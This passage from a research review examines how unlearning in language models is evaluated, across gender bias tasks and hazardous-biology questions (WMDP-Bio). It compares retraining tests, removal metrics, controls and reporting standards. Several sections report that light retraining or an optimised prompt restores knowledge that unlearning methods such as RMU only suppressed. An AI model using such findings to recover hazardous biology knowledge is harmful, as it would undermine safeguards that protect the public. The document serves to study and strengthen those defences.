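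They also asked questions at the end of a longer conversation. The RMU model's MMLU accuracy fell from 55.2% to 23.0% after an exchange about hazardous biology, but rose to about 61% after one about sociology. A nursing student who asked one question about a dangerous virus might therefore get useless answers on every subject for the rest of the conversation. For gradient ascent and NPO on Llama, earlier conversation usually raised the biology score by a few points, even when that conversation was about sociology.

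Part of this design would not work for gender, because there are only two labels and telling a model that "male" is wrong gives away the answer. Asking the model to reconsider would still be a fair test on both the biographies and the comments.

### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger developed a retraining test to check whether unlearning has removed knowledge from a model or only stopped the model from using it. The test teaches the model some of the unlearned facts again and measures its accuracy on the others. Because the facts are unrelated, relearning some should not help with the rest if the model has really lost them. If accuracy on the rest rises, the model probably had the knowledge all along.

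They start from a strict definition of removal. Let Y be the correct answer to a question, θ the original weights and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The information is gone if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

which means that the unlearned weights would look no different if the answer had been different. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Had it been 1949, a model that had truly lost this fact should have ended up with the same weights, apart from chance variation in training. The definition only suits facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

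Deeb and Roger tested Llama-3-8B on dates of historical events, on MMLU subjects and on a version of WMDP from which they had removed overlapping questions. In each case they retrained the unlearned model on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the remaining fifth, 157 questions. They did the same with the original model and calculated

recovery rate = accuracy of the retrained unlearned model / accuracy of the retrained original model.

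All three methods tested, including RMU, left most of the knowledge in the model at settings that preserved its other abilities. The recovery rate was at least 88% for each method. This slightly overstates the recovery because the rate includes correct guesses. If the original model scored 65%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 57%, which is about 80% of the way from chance to the original score.

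A fourth dataset consisted of invented people with random birth years, which the model first had to learn. Two of the three methods did far better on it, with recovery rates below 35%. This supports the worry about ConceptGuard that newly acquired knowledge is easier to remove. As a control, a model that had never learned the birth years went through the same retraining. It reached at most 31.2% on the held-out people, so the retraining itself revealed little about their birth years.

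*The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* (Roger, 2024), a post that accompanied the paper, concluded that existing methods were much closer to training a model to refuse than to removing information. A commenter objected that the test might be too strict. If everything about Harry Potter were removed from a model, its remaining knowledge might still outline what was missing, and a few facts could then be enough to infer the rest. The reply was that a model from which somebody can reconstruct the books is not safe either. That seems right for weapons knowledge, where it matters little whether the model remembers a fact or can work it out.

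Feng and colleagues raised a more serious objection in 2025, which is that a rise on held-out questions is not always a sign of surviving knowledge. They trained Phi-1.5, a small model that predates a well-known dataset about invented authors, on questions about some of those authors. It then got better at questions about the others, whom it could not have learned about before. The questions evidently contained shortcuts, and those in WMDP-Bio may too. The test therefore needs a control model that never had the knowledge, which is easy to arrange for facts about invented authors but very hard for biology.

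They also warn that a long prompt can smuggle in answers. One earlier test used a computer-optimised string of 100 tokens to raise the score on WMDP-Bio to nearly 55%. Such a string can hold about 1,500 bits. Recording the correct letter for 55% of some 1,300 questions takes about

1,300 × 0.55 × 2 = 1,430 bits,

so in principle the string could have contained the answers. Whether it did is another matter, but a test that leaves this much room cannot settle where the answers came from.

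The newest results are still hard to explain by shortcuts or re-teaching. Ataee and Triantafillou gave a fixed amount of retraining to models that had unlearned dangerous biology and cyberattacks. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on WMDP-Bio and its accuracy on MMLU before the retraining. The original model scored 69.8% on WMDP-Bio and 66.3% on MMLU. Adaptive-RMU is a variant of RMU.

| Method | WMDP-Bio before retraining | WMDP-Bio after retraining | MMLU before retraining |
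|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 32.9% | 69.4% | 64.3% |
| Adaptive-RMU | 26.9% | 68.7% | 60.4% |
| NPO | 52.9% | 69.4% | 63.1% |
| SimNPO | 50.2% | 69.7% | 60.9% |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7% | 24.7% | 26.9% |
| LoKU with FILA | 23.4% | 24.8% | 25.6% |

After retraining, every method that left the model usable lost its whole effect. Three other methods had barely changed the model, and the same retraining raised those models' scores by less than one point. They should have gained more if the retraining had taught many new answers. The RMU model's score on ordinary biology also rose from 60.0% to its original level of 77.5%, so RMU seems to have suppressed dangerous and harmless biology together.

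Models treated with gradient ascent and LoKU resisted retraining only because these methods had ruined them. *SHRED* similarly notes that a lower score on WMDP's cyberattack questions can come from removing the knowledge or from wider damage to the model. A retraining result is therefore hard to interpret without an MMLU score, which helps show whether the model's general abilities are intact.

A large change inside the model also doesn't show that the knowledge has gone. Ataee and Triantafillou measured how strongly each weight affects the model's predictions on hazardous text, and how much unlearning changed that effect. Across 11 models, those with larger changes tended to recover more after retraining (rank correlation 0.65). This makes sense if the change is a disruption that training can undo.

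Some researchers now build methods to withstand retraining. Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, repeatedly train a copy of the model to regain the knowledge and use the copy to find which weights to change. For each weight, let g_u be the change that unlearning calls for and g_r the one that would help on harmless text. They apply

g = g_u if g_u and g_r have the same sign, and 0 otherwise,

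so that no single update should harm other abilities. After retraining, accuracy on WMDP-Bio stayed below the 43.5% of a model that had undergone the same retraining but no unlearning. The method did better than TAR, an earlier one with the same aim. But the models were small, and the check for damage left out MMLU's questions on biology and health, where damage is most likely. Sondej and colleagues acknowledge that they have yet to run the test with independent facts, which would help to show whether the knowledge is gone or just harder to recover.

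### Why a score below chance is also a failure

If a model labels 80 of 100 women "male" and 80 of 100 men "female" after unlearning, its labels still contain information about gender, because reversing them gives the right gender 80% of the time. Yet its accuracy is 20%, which looks like better unlearning than the 50% expected from chance.

With equal numbers of women and men and the same accuracy a for both, each answer carries

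1 + a · log₂ a + (1 − a) · log₂(1 − a)

bits of information about gender. This is the same for a and for 1 − a.

| Accuracy | Accuracy after reversing the answers | Information per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1 bit |
| 20% | 80% | 0.28 bits |
| 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| 80% | 20% | 0.28 bits |
| 100% | 0% | 1 bit |

A method that rewards wrong answers can push a model's accuracy below chance. Deeb and Roger's definition does not count this as removal, because a model that has learned to answer the opposite of the truth has weights that depend on the truth. The comments on Roger's post include a similar example, in which someone replaces every fact about Harry Potter with its opposite and a reader recovers the originals by swapping them back.

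In a balanced set with two labels, a score of exactly 50% means that the answers alone are independent of gender. But someone who also knows the person's profession may still be able to infer their gender from the answers.

The problem is smaller for the biology questions. A model that always avoided the right answer would score 0%, but each of its answers would rule out only one of four options. Someone guessing among the other three would be right a third of the time, compared with a quarter without the model.

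### Matching the check to the meaning of removal

The pronoun swap that De-Arteaga and colleagues used is the most direct check of whether a model uses gender. The spuriousness score is less direct, and a probe cannot establish this. Probes are the right tool for testing whether gender can be read from the vectors, preferably several non-linear ones that compare women and men in the same profession. For testing whether knowledge is absent from the weights, the retraining test is the most demanding of the checks here, while new question forms and follow-up questions can catch failures with less effort. Passing the retraining test still does not prove that the knowledge is gone. Deeb and Roger note that a method might hide each fact in a different part of the model, so that recovering some would not expose the rest.

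The retraining test suits the biology questions, but it reveals little about gender that is visible in the text. If a model that answers the gender question at random is retrained on biographies with correct labels, it will soon learn to answer "female" when the text contains "she", including in biographies it wasn't trained on. A model that had never learned anything about these people would do the same. Because the held-out prompts contain the answers, the rise in accuracy shows only that the model can read gender from the text.

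*K-Bench* (Yu, Jiang et al., 2026) separates these cases for private information such as dates of birth. It places each secret in the model's weights, in the prompt or in a database that the model can search. It checks the model's reasoning, searches, search results and final answer. When the secret was in the prompt or the database, the model revealed it in at least one of these on 22–86% of queries. Tests that look only for information in the weights would have reported no leak. A biography's pronouns also reach the model through the prompt.

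Stereotypes, by contrast, are in the weights. But a retraining test would also be hard to use on them, because it needs facts that can't be inferred from each other. A model that relearns that nurses are usually women could guess the same about midwives.

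## What a fair comparison across the three tasks would require

Nobody can yet say which unlearning method works best across the biographies, the comments and the biology questions, because researchers test methods on different data and models and tune them to different degrees. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes how the lack of a unified evaluation standard makes direct comparison difficult in unlearning research generally. A few shared rules for data, models and tuning would remove most of these differences. Even then, researchers should probably publish a separate result for each task, since the same score means something different on each.

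### The three tasks side by side

| | Biographies (Bias in Bios) | Comments (ToxicBias) | Biology questions (WMDP-Bio) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the concept information lies | Input: pronouns, names, words like "husband" | Input: mentions of men or women | Weights |
| Main-task labels | 28 professions | 2 | 4 options (SciQ) |
| Concept labels | 2 | 2 | 4 options |
| Chance level | 50% if balanced, 54% in the full dataset | 50% if balanced, but the label shares are unpublished | 25%, or slightly more if the options contain hints |
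| Texts available for testing | Part of about 397,000 | 41 in the gender category's test set, thousands in the Jigsaw data | 1,273 |
| What a method may train on | Training biographies with gender labels | Training comments with gender labels | Biology papers, but not the questions |
| What it must keep | Professions, and who is who in a text | Recognising toxicity, including attacks on a gender | Ordinary biology, especially virology |

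The first row makes the biggest difference, because it determines what a score at chance level means.

### The removal fraction

A fall from 96% to 57% on a two-label task is hard to compare with a fall from 61% to 30% on a four-option one. The removal fraction, already applied to RMU's results on virology, puts both on the same scale:

removal fraction = (start − end) / (start − chance).

It is 0 if concept accuracy has not changed and 1 if that accuracy has reached chance. The values below use the accuracies that Nag and colleagues report for MPSelectTune with Llama-3.1-8B and assume balanced genders.

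| Task | Start | End | Chance | Removal fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 96.3% | 56.6% | 50% | 0.86 |
| Comments | 83.4% | 58.3% | 50% | 0.75 |
| Biology questions | 61.3% | 29.9% | 25% | 0.87 |

The model ends up with similar accuracy on the biographies and the comments, but it started lower on the comments, so the method removed less there.

However, the fraction depends heavily on the chance level. If 55% of the ToxicBias comments had the same gender label, their value would be 0.88. If the biographies had the full dataset's 54% share of men, their value would be 0.94. The biology questions would then have the lowest value of the three instead of the highest, even though the model's answers would be the same.

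The result also depends on the starting point. It is 0.75 when measured from the original model and 0.81 when measured from a model with plain fine-tuning on the comments, which raises gender accuracy to 94.3%. The first comparison shows how much a user would notice, while the second shows how much the method removed compared with similar training that did not try to unlearn anything. Either is reasonable, but researchers should say which they use.

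The fraction has no meaning for a model that starts below chance. Llama-2 went from 19.7% to 25.1% on the biology questions, which gives

(19.7 − 25.1) / (19.7 − 25) = 1.02.

A model that starts at chance can look perfectly unlearned even though it had no measurable knowledge to remove. The measure is nearly as unreliable for models that start just above chance. Mistral's accuracy fell from 35.3% to 30.3%, which removed a fraction of 0.49 of its margin over chance (25%). If its final accuracy had been one point higher, that fraction would have been 0.10 lower.

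Finally, a model that starts at 100% and then always names the wrong gender gets a fraction of 2. A safer version measures the distance from chance in either direction:

1 − |end − chance| / (start − chance).

This gives 0 for the model that is always wrong, as it should.

### The same texts and labels

Every method should be tested on the same texts, split the same way into training, validation and test sets. Using an easier version of the data can affect the results more than the choice of method. For example, leaving the job title in the biographies seems to raise profession accuracy by 15 to 20 points.

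Many researchers also test a method on the same examples they used for training. Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied this practice in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, using models that read images as well as text. In a representative case, the model seemed both to forget more and to retain more on its training examples than on new ones. They accept that testing on training examples may be adequate for a password, which is always the same string. But photographs can show Tokyo Tower from any angle, and a model that has unlearned the tower should also fail to recognize it in new photographs. Gender is more like the tower, because a biography can reveal it in many ways.

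The prompt should not reveal which questions the model is supposed to fail. *Position* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a critique of unlearning benchmarks, describes a method that used a classifier to recognise WMDP questions. The testing software put a line naming the subject before every question, and the classifier relied on the word "college", which appeared only with the harmless ones. Without that line, it was right only 37% of the time. MPSelectTune's biology prompts may have a similar flaw, because the dangerous question comes second in every printed example. Researchers could fix this by shuffling the order and adding some pairs in which both questions are harmless.

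Methods should also have access to the same labels and other data. If one method can use profession labels to decide what to preserve and another cannot, their results belong in separate tables. The same applies if their retain sets differ. Li and colleagues gave RMU only encyclopedia text, while Wang and colleagues also gave their method harmless academic papers, which should make it easier to preserve ordinary biology knowledge.

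*CALIBURN* (2026) shows one way to handle such differences. It proposes a method that needs no retain set and compares it on WMDP with methods that need a retain set or pairs of contrasting texts. The results table marks the methods that had extra data, and the comparison includes a version of RMU trained on the forget set alone.

### Equal tuning

Chew and colleagues compared RMU with KL Min, which makes the model worse on the forget set while keeping its predictions on the retain set close to the originals. At a learning rate of 0.00001, RMU easily outperformed KL Min, which seemed to have no effect. At five times that rate, KL Min outperformed RMU by a wide margin. Two studies that each used one of these rates for both methods would have confidently reached opposite conclusions.

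*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025), a shared software framework for unlearning research, gave every method 27 tuning trials. This is much fairer than the common practice of tuning only one's own method. *BLADE* (2026), for example, ran most competing methods with OpenUnlearning's default settings but adjusted two settings of its own method for each benchmark.

Giving every method the same number of trials still does not treat them quite equally, because methods with more settings need more trials. Twenty-seven trials are enough to test every combination of three values for three settings, but a method with five settings would need 32 to test even two values of each. The range of values also matters. Dorna and colleagues tried target lengths of 1, 10 and 100 for RMU's vectors, which may suit their small model, but Li and colleagues needed 300 for two other models. Researchers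 should therefore publish the ranges they searched along with the number of trials.

*UnlearningSoup* (2026) attributes much of the practical burden of unlearning to repeated tuning, and tries to avoid some of it by mixing the weights of models instead of training new ones. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) reports that a single final evaluation cost about $180 in fees for the language model that graded the answers, so its tuning relied on a cheaper substitute score. The three tasks here don't need a grader, but training still takes time. One run of MPSelectTune on the biographies takes about 9 hours, so 27 trials would take ten days on one graphics processor, for just one task and one model. A smaller tuning budget would be acceptable if every method had the same one.

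Researchers do not all agree on which data they may use to choose settings. Dorna and colleagues allow tuning on the forget set itself, because the aim in their main test is to delete exactly those records. That seems right for a known list of records. For a concept, tuning on the forget set would favour settings that suit the listed examples, so a separate set of texts is better. For the biology task, researchers can choose settings with half of the questions and report the score on the other half, as Ashuach and colleagues did for CRISP.

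### Whole curves instead of single points

Most methods have a setting that controls how strongly they unlearn. Raising it usually lowers both concept accuracy and main-task accuracy. If one method has a gender accuracy of 55% and a profession accuracy of 70%, and another has 60% and 78%, neither is clearly better. Plotting main-task accuracy against concept accuracy across each method's settings shows whether one method keeps higher main-task accuracy at every level of concept accuracy.

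Where a full curve is too expensive, there is a cheap substitute. *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (2024) suggests mixing the model's weights from before and after unlearning:

mixed weights = (1 − α) · weights before + α · weights after.

Setting α = 0 gives the original model, and α = 1 gives the unlearned one. Researchers adjust α for each method until all the models perform equally well on the material they should keep, then compare how much each has forgotten. According to the same paper, the improvements claimed for existing methods often do not match the best available trade-off between removal and retention.

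*GRU* (2025) applies this procedure at three levels, where the model keeps 85%, 90% or 95% of its original performance. On multiple-choice tests, these levels are less strict than they sound, because the original score includes points a model could get by guessing. A model that scores 65% on MMLU could fall to 61.75% and still keep 95% of its score. But guessing alone would score 25%, and keeping 95% of the 40 points above that would require a score of 63%.

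Mixing weights doesn't work for methods like ICUL, which change only the prompt. Researchers would have to vary something else, such as the number of relabelled examples.

### Capable models and enough questions

A model should be clearly able to do both tasks before unlearning. This would exclude Llama-2 from the biology pair. A reasonable minimum might be 20 points above chance on the concept task. The exact number is arbitrary, but with that margin a one-point error in the final score changes the removal fraction by only 0.05.

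The test also has to be large enough. For two balanced labels, a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 2.5 points takes about

(1.96 × 0.5 / 0.025)² ≈ 1,540

texts. WMDP-Bio comes close to this precision with its 1,273 questions, since accuracy varies a little less near 25%. The biographies are plentiful, but for the comments a test this precise would need the larger Jigsaw data.

When two methods answer the same questions, researchers can compare them more precisely by counting the questions on which they differ. If only the first method's model is right on b of the n questions and only the second's on c, the difference in accuracy is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

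√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

Suppose two models answer the 1,273 biology questions, and only the first is right on 150 of them and only the second on 120. Their accuracies differ by 2.4 points with a standard error of 1.3, so the true difference could be zero. Many published differences between unlearning methods are smaller than 2.4 points.

Averages over prompts can hide a failure. Chew and colleagues applied RMU to LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that reads images and text. On multiple-choice questions about the things it was meant to forget, accuracy fell from 74.9% to 4.5% when a picture showed the thing, but only from 79.9% to 74.1% when the text named it. The two final scores average 39%, although the model still answered most of the text questions correctly. The gap between prompts is smaller for MPSelectTune but still matters. With Llama-2 on the biographies, the removal fraction is 0.87 for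 the average prompt type and 0.71 for the worst, both measured from the average starting accuracy.

The worst-case score is usually too high because it is the highest of several noisy scores. If a model guessed gender at random for all 12 prompt types on a test of 200 comments, each score would have a standard error of about 3.5 points. If the errors were independent, the highest of the 12 would average about 1.6 standard errors above 50%, or nearly 56%. The model would seem to reveal gender under its worst prompt type even though it was only guessing. Researchers can avoid this by finding the worst prompt type with one half of the test set and measuring accuracy for that type on the other half.

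### Retention close to the concept

MMLU contains few questions close to the concept, so for *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) had GPT-5.2 write 100 safe biology questions on the same topics as WMDP-Bio. They tested Zephyr-7B on them before and after RMU.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | 65.9% | 31.7% |
| MMLU | 58.7% | 57.6% |
| High-school and college biology (MMLU) | 72.0% | 69.2% |
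| 100 safe, closely related questions | 98% | 47% |

If the new questions have four options, like the questions they imitate, the removal fraction is 0.84 for the dangerous questions and 0.70 for the safe ones. This loss barely shows in MMLU scores, even in the biology subjects.

Diamant and colleagues had an expert check a similar set of questions about cybersecurity, but not the new biology questions. Scores of 98% for Zephyr-7B and 100% for Llama-3-8B also suggest that the biology questions are easier than the intended expert level. Still, a fall of 51 points on easy, harmless questions is concerning. A standard test should include a larger set of questions that virologists have checked.

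Thaker and colleagues showed that even the ordinary MMLU score can change sharply after a small edit to the questions. In each question, they replaced one wrong option with "SARS-CoV-2", the virus that causes COVID-19 and a term common in the WMDP forget set. This should make a question no harder, and the original Zephyr-7B generally did better on the edited questions. After RMU, the model's MMLU accuracy fell by 28 points, to near chance. A fair comparison should therefore include harmless questions that happen to mention a virus.

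Researchers may not predict which subjects unlearning will harm. Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *REVIVING YOUR MNEME*, developed a way to search for them. They ran about 200 million tokens of general text through a model before and after unlearning, and trained a kind of sparse autoencoder on the vectors from both runs. They then looked for features that unlearning had weakened or strengthened, and used a language model to describe each feature and name its subject. After RMU, the method identified the affected MMLU subjects with over 90% accuracy on each of three models, compared with 47% for random guessing. It could help researchers decide what to test, but it can't replace the tests.

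The gender tasks also need to be paired with closely related questions. For the biographies, these could be about whom "she" refers to in a passage with two people, and for the comments, about whether a remark is sexist. A model that fails these questions has lost more than the experiment was supposed to remove.

### Use as well as readability

On the gender tasks, a comparison should report separately whether the model uses gender for the main task and whether it reveals gender. Swapping pronouns is the most direct way to measure whether the model uses gender, but the toxicity test should include only comments for which the swap ought not to change the prediction.

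Any measure of how much a model uses a concept also needs plain fine-tuning as a baseline. With Llama-3.1 on the biographies, plain fine-tuning cut the spuriousness score from 0.100 to 0.030, and MPSelectTune reached 0.019. Most of the apparent reduction in the use of gender therefore came with ordinary training on the main task.

On the biology questions, the retraining test takes the place of the swap.

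### Controls

A method should beat simple alternatives, starting with plain fine-tuning. Nag and colleagues include this control and another that fine-tunes on reversed concept labels. With Llama-3.1, training on reversed labels lowered accuracy on the biology questions from 61.3% to 42.4%. Training on wrong answers alone therefore achieved over half of the possible reduction (a removal fraction of 0.52), although MMLU accuracy also fell by more than 8 points.

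Another control is to tell the original model not to reveal the person's gender, or to refuse questions about biological weapons. This takes almost no effort. If the model refuses, researchers should also compare the probabilities it assigns to the permitted answers.

For the biographies, a third control is to delete names, pronouns and other gendered words from the input. Any method that edits the model should give a better trade-off than this deletion. The control is less useful for the comments, since it can remove the words that make a remark sexist.

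The closest equivalent for biology is a filter that blocks dangerous questions. Thaker and colleagues trained a classifier on half of the WMDP and MMLU questions and tested it on the other half.

| Version of Zephyr-7B | WMDP-Bio | College biology | Virology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.7% | 68.1% | 52.4% | 58.1% |
| RMU | 31.2% | 63.2% | 25.9% | 57.1% |
| Filter | 31.7% | 69.4% | 49.4% | 54.1% |

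The filter matches RMU on the dangerous questions and preserves nearly all of the virology score. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the filter was trained on questions in the test's format, and a classifier trained on the biology papers instead did no better than guessing. Like a removable adapter, the filter offers no protection once people can download the model. But for a company that serves its model over the internet, a filter may well be the better choice. Researchers who claim a practical benefit from unlearning should explain who might attack the model and with what access.

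### What existing evaluation suites already cover

OpenUnlearning is the most developed attempt at a standard. It covers WMDP, TOFU, which has questions about 200 invented authors, and MUSE, which uses news articles and books. At publication it included nine unlearning methods, 16 evaluation measures, and tests of whether forgetting survives retraining or storing the weights at lower precision. In November 2026, *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* used it for all its experiments.

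Dorna and colleagues also tested the measures. They trained 30 models on texts containing facts about some of the invented authors and another 30 on similar texts without those facts. A good measure should give higher scores to the models trained on the facts. Across all pairs with one model from each group, ROUGE, which counts overlapping words, did this only 79% of the time. Extraction strength, which reflects how little of an answer one has to supply before the model completes the rest, did so 92% of the time.

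Checking unlearned models against models that never learned the concept would be valuable for all three tasks. Researchers could perhaps train such models for virology, but not for gender.

Thaker and colleagues do not provide a suite, but several of their recommendations match the rules above.

| Rule | OpenUnlearning | Thaker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Same inputs and splits | Shared data and code, but no gender dataset | Hold back questions, including some in new formats |
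| Equal access to data | Common forget and retain sets | Specify the data to unlearn |
| Equal tuning | 27 trials per method, but one chosen point instead of a curve | Not covered |
| Capable models | Yes on TOFU, where the model learns the facts first | Prefer facts taught by fine-tuning |
| Worst case and intervals | Reworded and adversarial questions, but no intervals in the main results | Several question formats |
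| Close relatives | Partly, through TOFU's questions about other authors | Questions that mix forgotten and retained material |
| Use of the concept | Not covered | Not covered |
| Controls | A model that never had the forget set | Keyword filter and classifier |

MPSelectTune already follows the advice to mix material to keep with material to forget, since every prompt covers both. Neither source addresses the use of a concept in another task, which is the main concern with gender. Thaker and colleagues prefer to reserve the word "unlearning" for removing specific training data, and to call removing a general topic "censorship" or "alignment". By that definition, none of the three tasks would count as unlearning.

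### One ranking or separate reports

A single ranking helps people choose a method, and fixing the score in advance makes it harder for researchers to highlight whichever result favours their own method. The formula can also penalise methods that do well on one measure but poorly on another, as the harmonic mean does. Dorna and colleagues used the harmonic mean, following a 2025 competition.

Their results are also the best argument against it. They ranked eight methods on TOFU twice, first by forgetting, privacy and general usefulness, and then without privacy. Privacy here means how closely the model's behaviour on the forgotten texts resembles that of a model never trained on them. GradDiff makes the model worse on the forget set and better on the retain set, and AltPO trains the model to give plausible alternative answers.

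| Method | Score with privacy | Score without privacy |
|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| AltPO | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| NPO | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| GradDiff | 0.009 | 0.87 |

GradDiff comes last of the eight methods in the first ranking and first in the second. Unlearning tries to imitate a model that was never trained on the forget set, but that model would score only 0.47 by the second formula, lower than six of the eight methods. (The published table lists 0.58, apparently copied from the first ranking.) A formula that looks sensible can therefore rank the ideal result near the bottom. Dorna and colleagues acknowledge that different schemes produce very different rankings and leave the choice of scheme open.

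Combining the three concept tasks into one score would be even harder, because the average depends on the chance levels used. MPSelectTune's average removal fraction is 0.82 with balanced labels, but about 0.9 with the alternative chance levels for the two gender tasks. Any weights given to the tasks would also be arbitrary, as with the two removal tests in SAEBench. A company that screens job applications cares about gender, while one that releases a model for download may care only about dangerous biology.

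Reporting results separately for each task seems clearly better than combining them into one score. Within one task, ranking the methods is reasonable if they all retain the same amount of general ability and closely related knowledge. Someone who needs a method for all three tasks can set a minimum score for each and discard any method that falls below one of them. Choosing the minimums is still a judgement, but others can see and dispute it more easily than a weight inside a formula.

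### A short reporting template

A comparison should report at least the following for each method, model and task. The right-hand column gives the example of MPSelectTune with Llama-2-7B on the biographies, the case Nag and colleagues document in the most detail.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Dataset version, test size and label shares | Job titles apparently left in; size and shares not stated |
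| Training data and labels | 8,400 examples with profession and gender labels |
| Tuning trials and the data for choosing settings | Not stated |
| Main-task accuracy, before and after | 89.5% → 99.8% |
| Average concept accuracy, before and after | 93.4% → 55.6% |
| Concept accuracy for the worst prompt type, after | 62.7% |
| Confidence intervals | None |
| Removal fraction, with the chance level | 0.87 if chance is 50%, 0.96 if it is 54% |
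| Trade-off curve | None |
| MMLU, before and after | 43.9% → 42.9% |
| Close relatives of the concept | Not tested |
| Use of the concept, before and after | Spuriousness score 0.132 → 0.011 |
| Controls | Plain fine-tuning: gender accuracy 99.96%, spuriousness score 0.019; no refusal instruction or word deletion |
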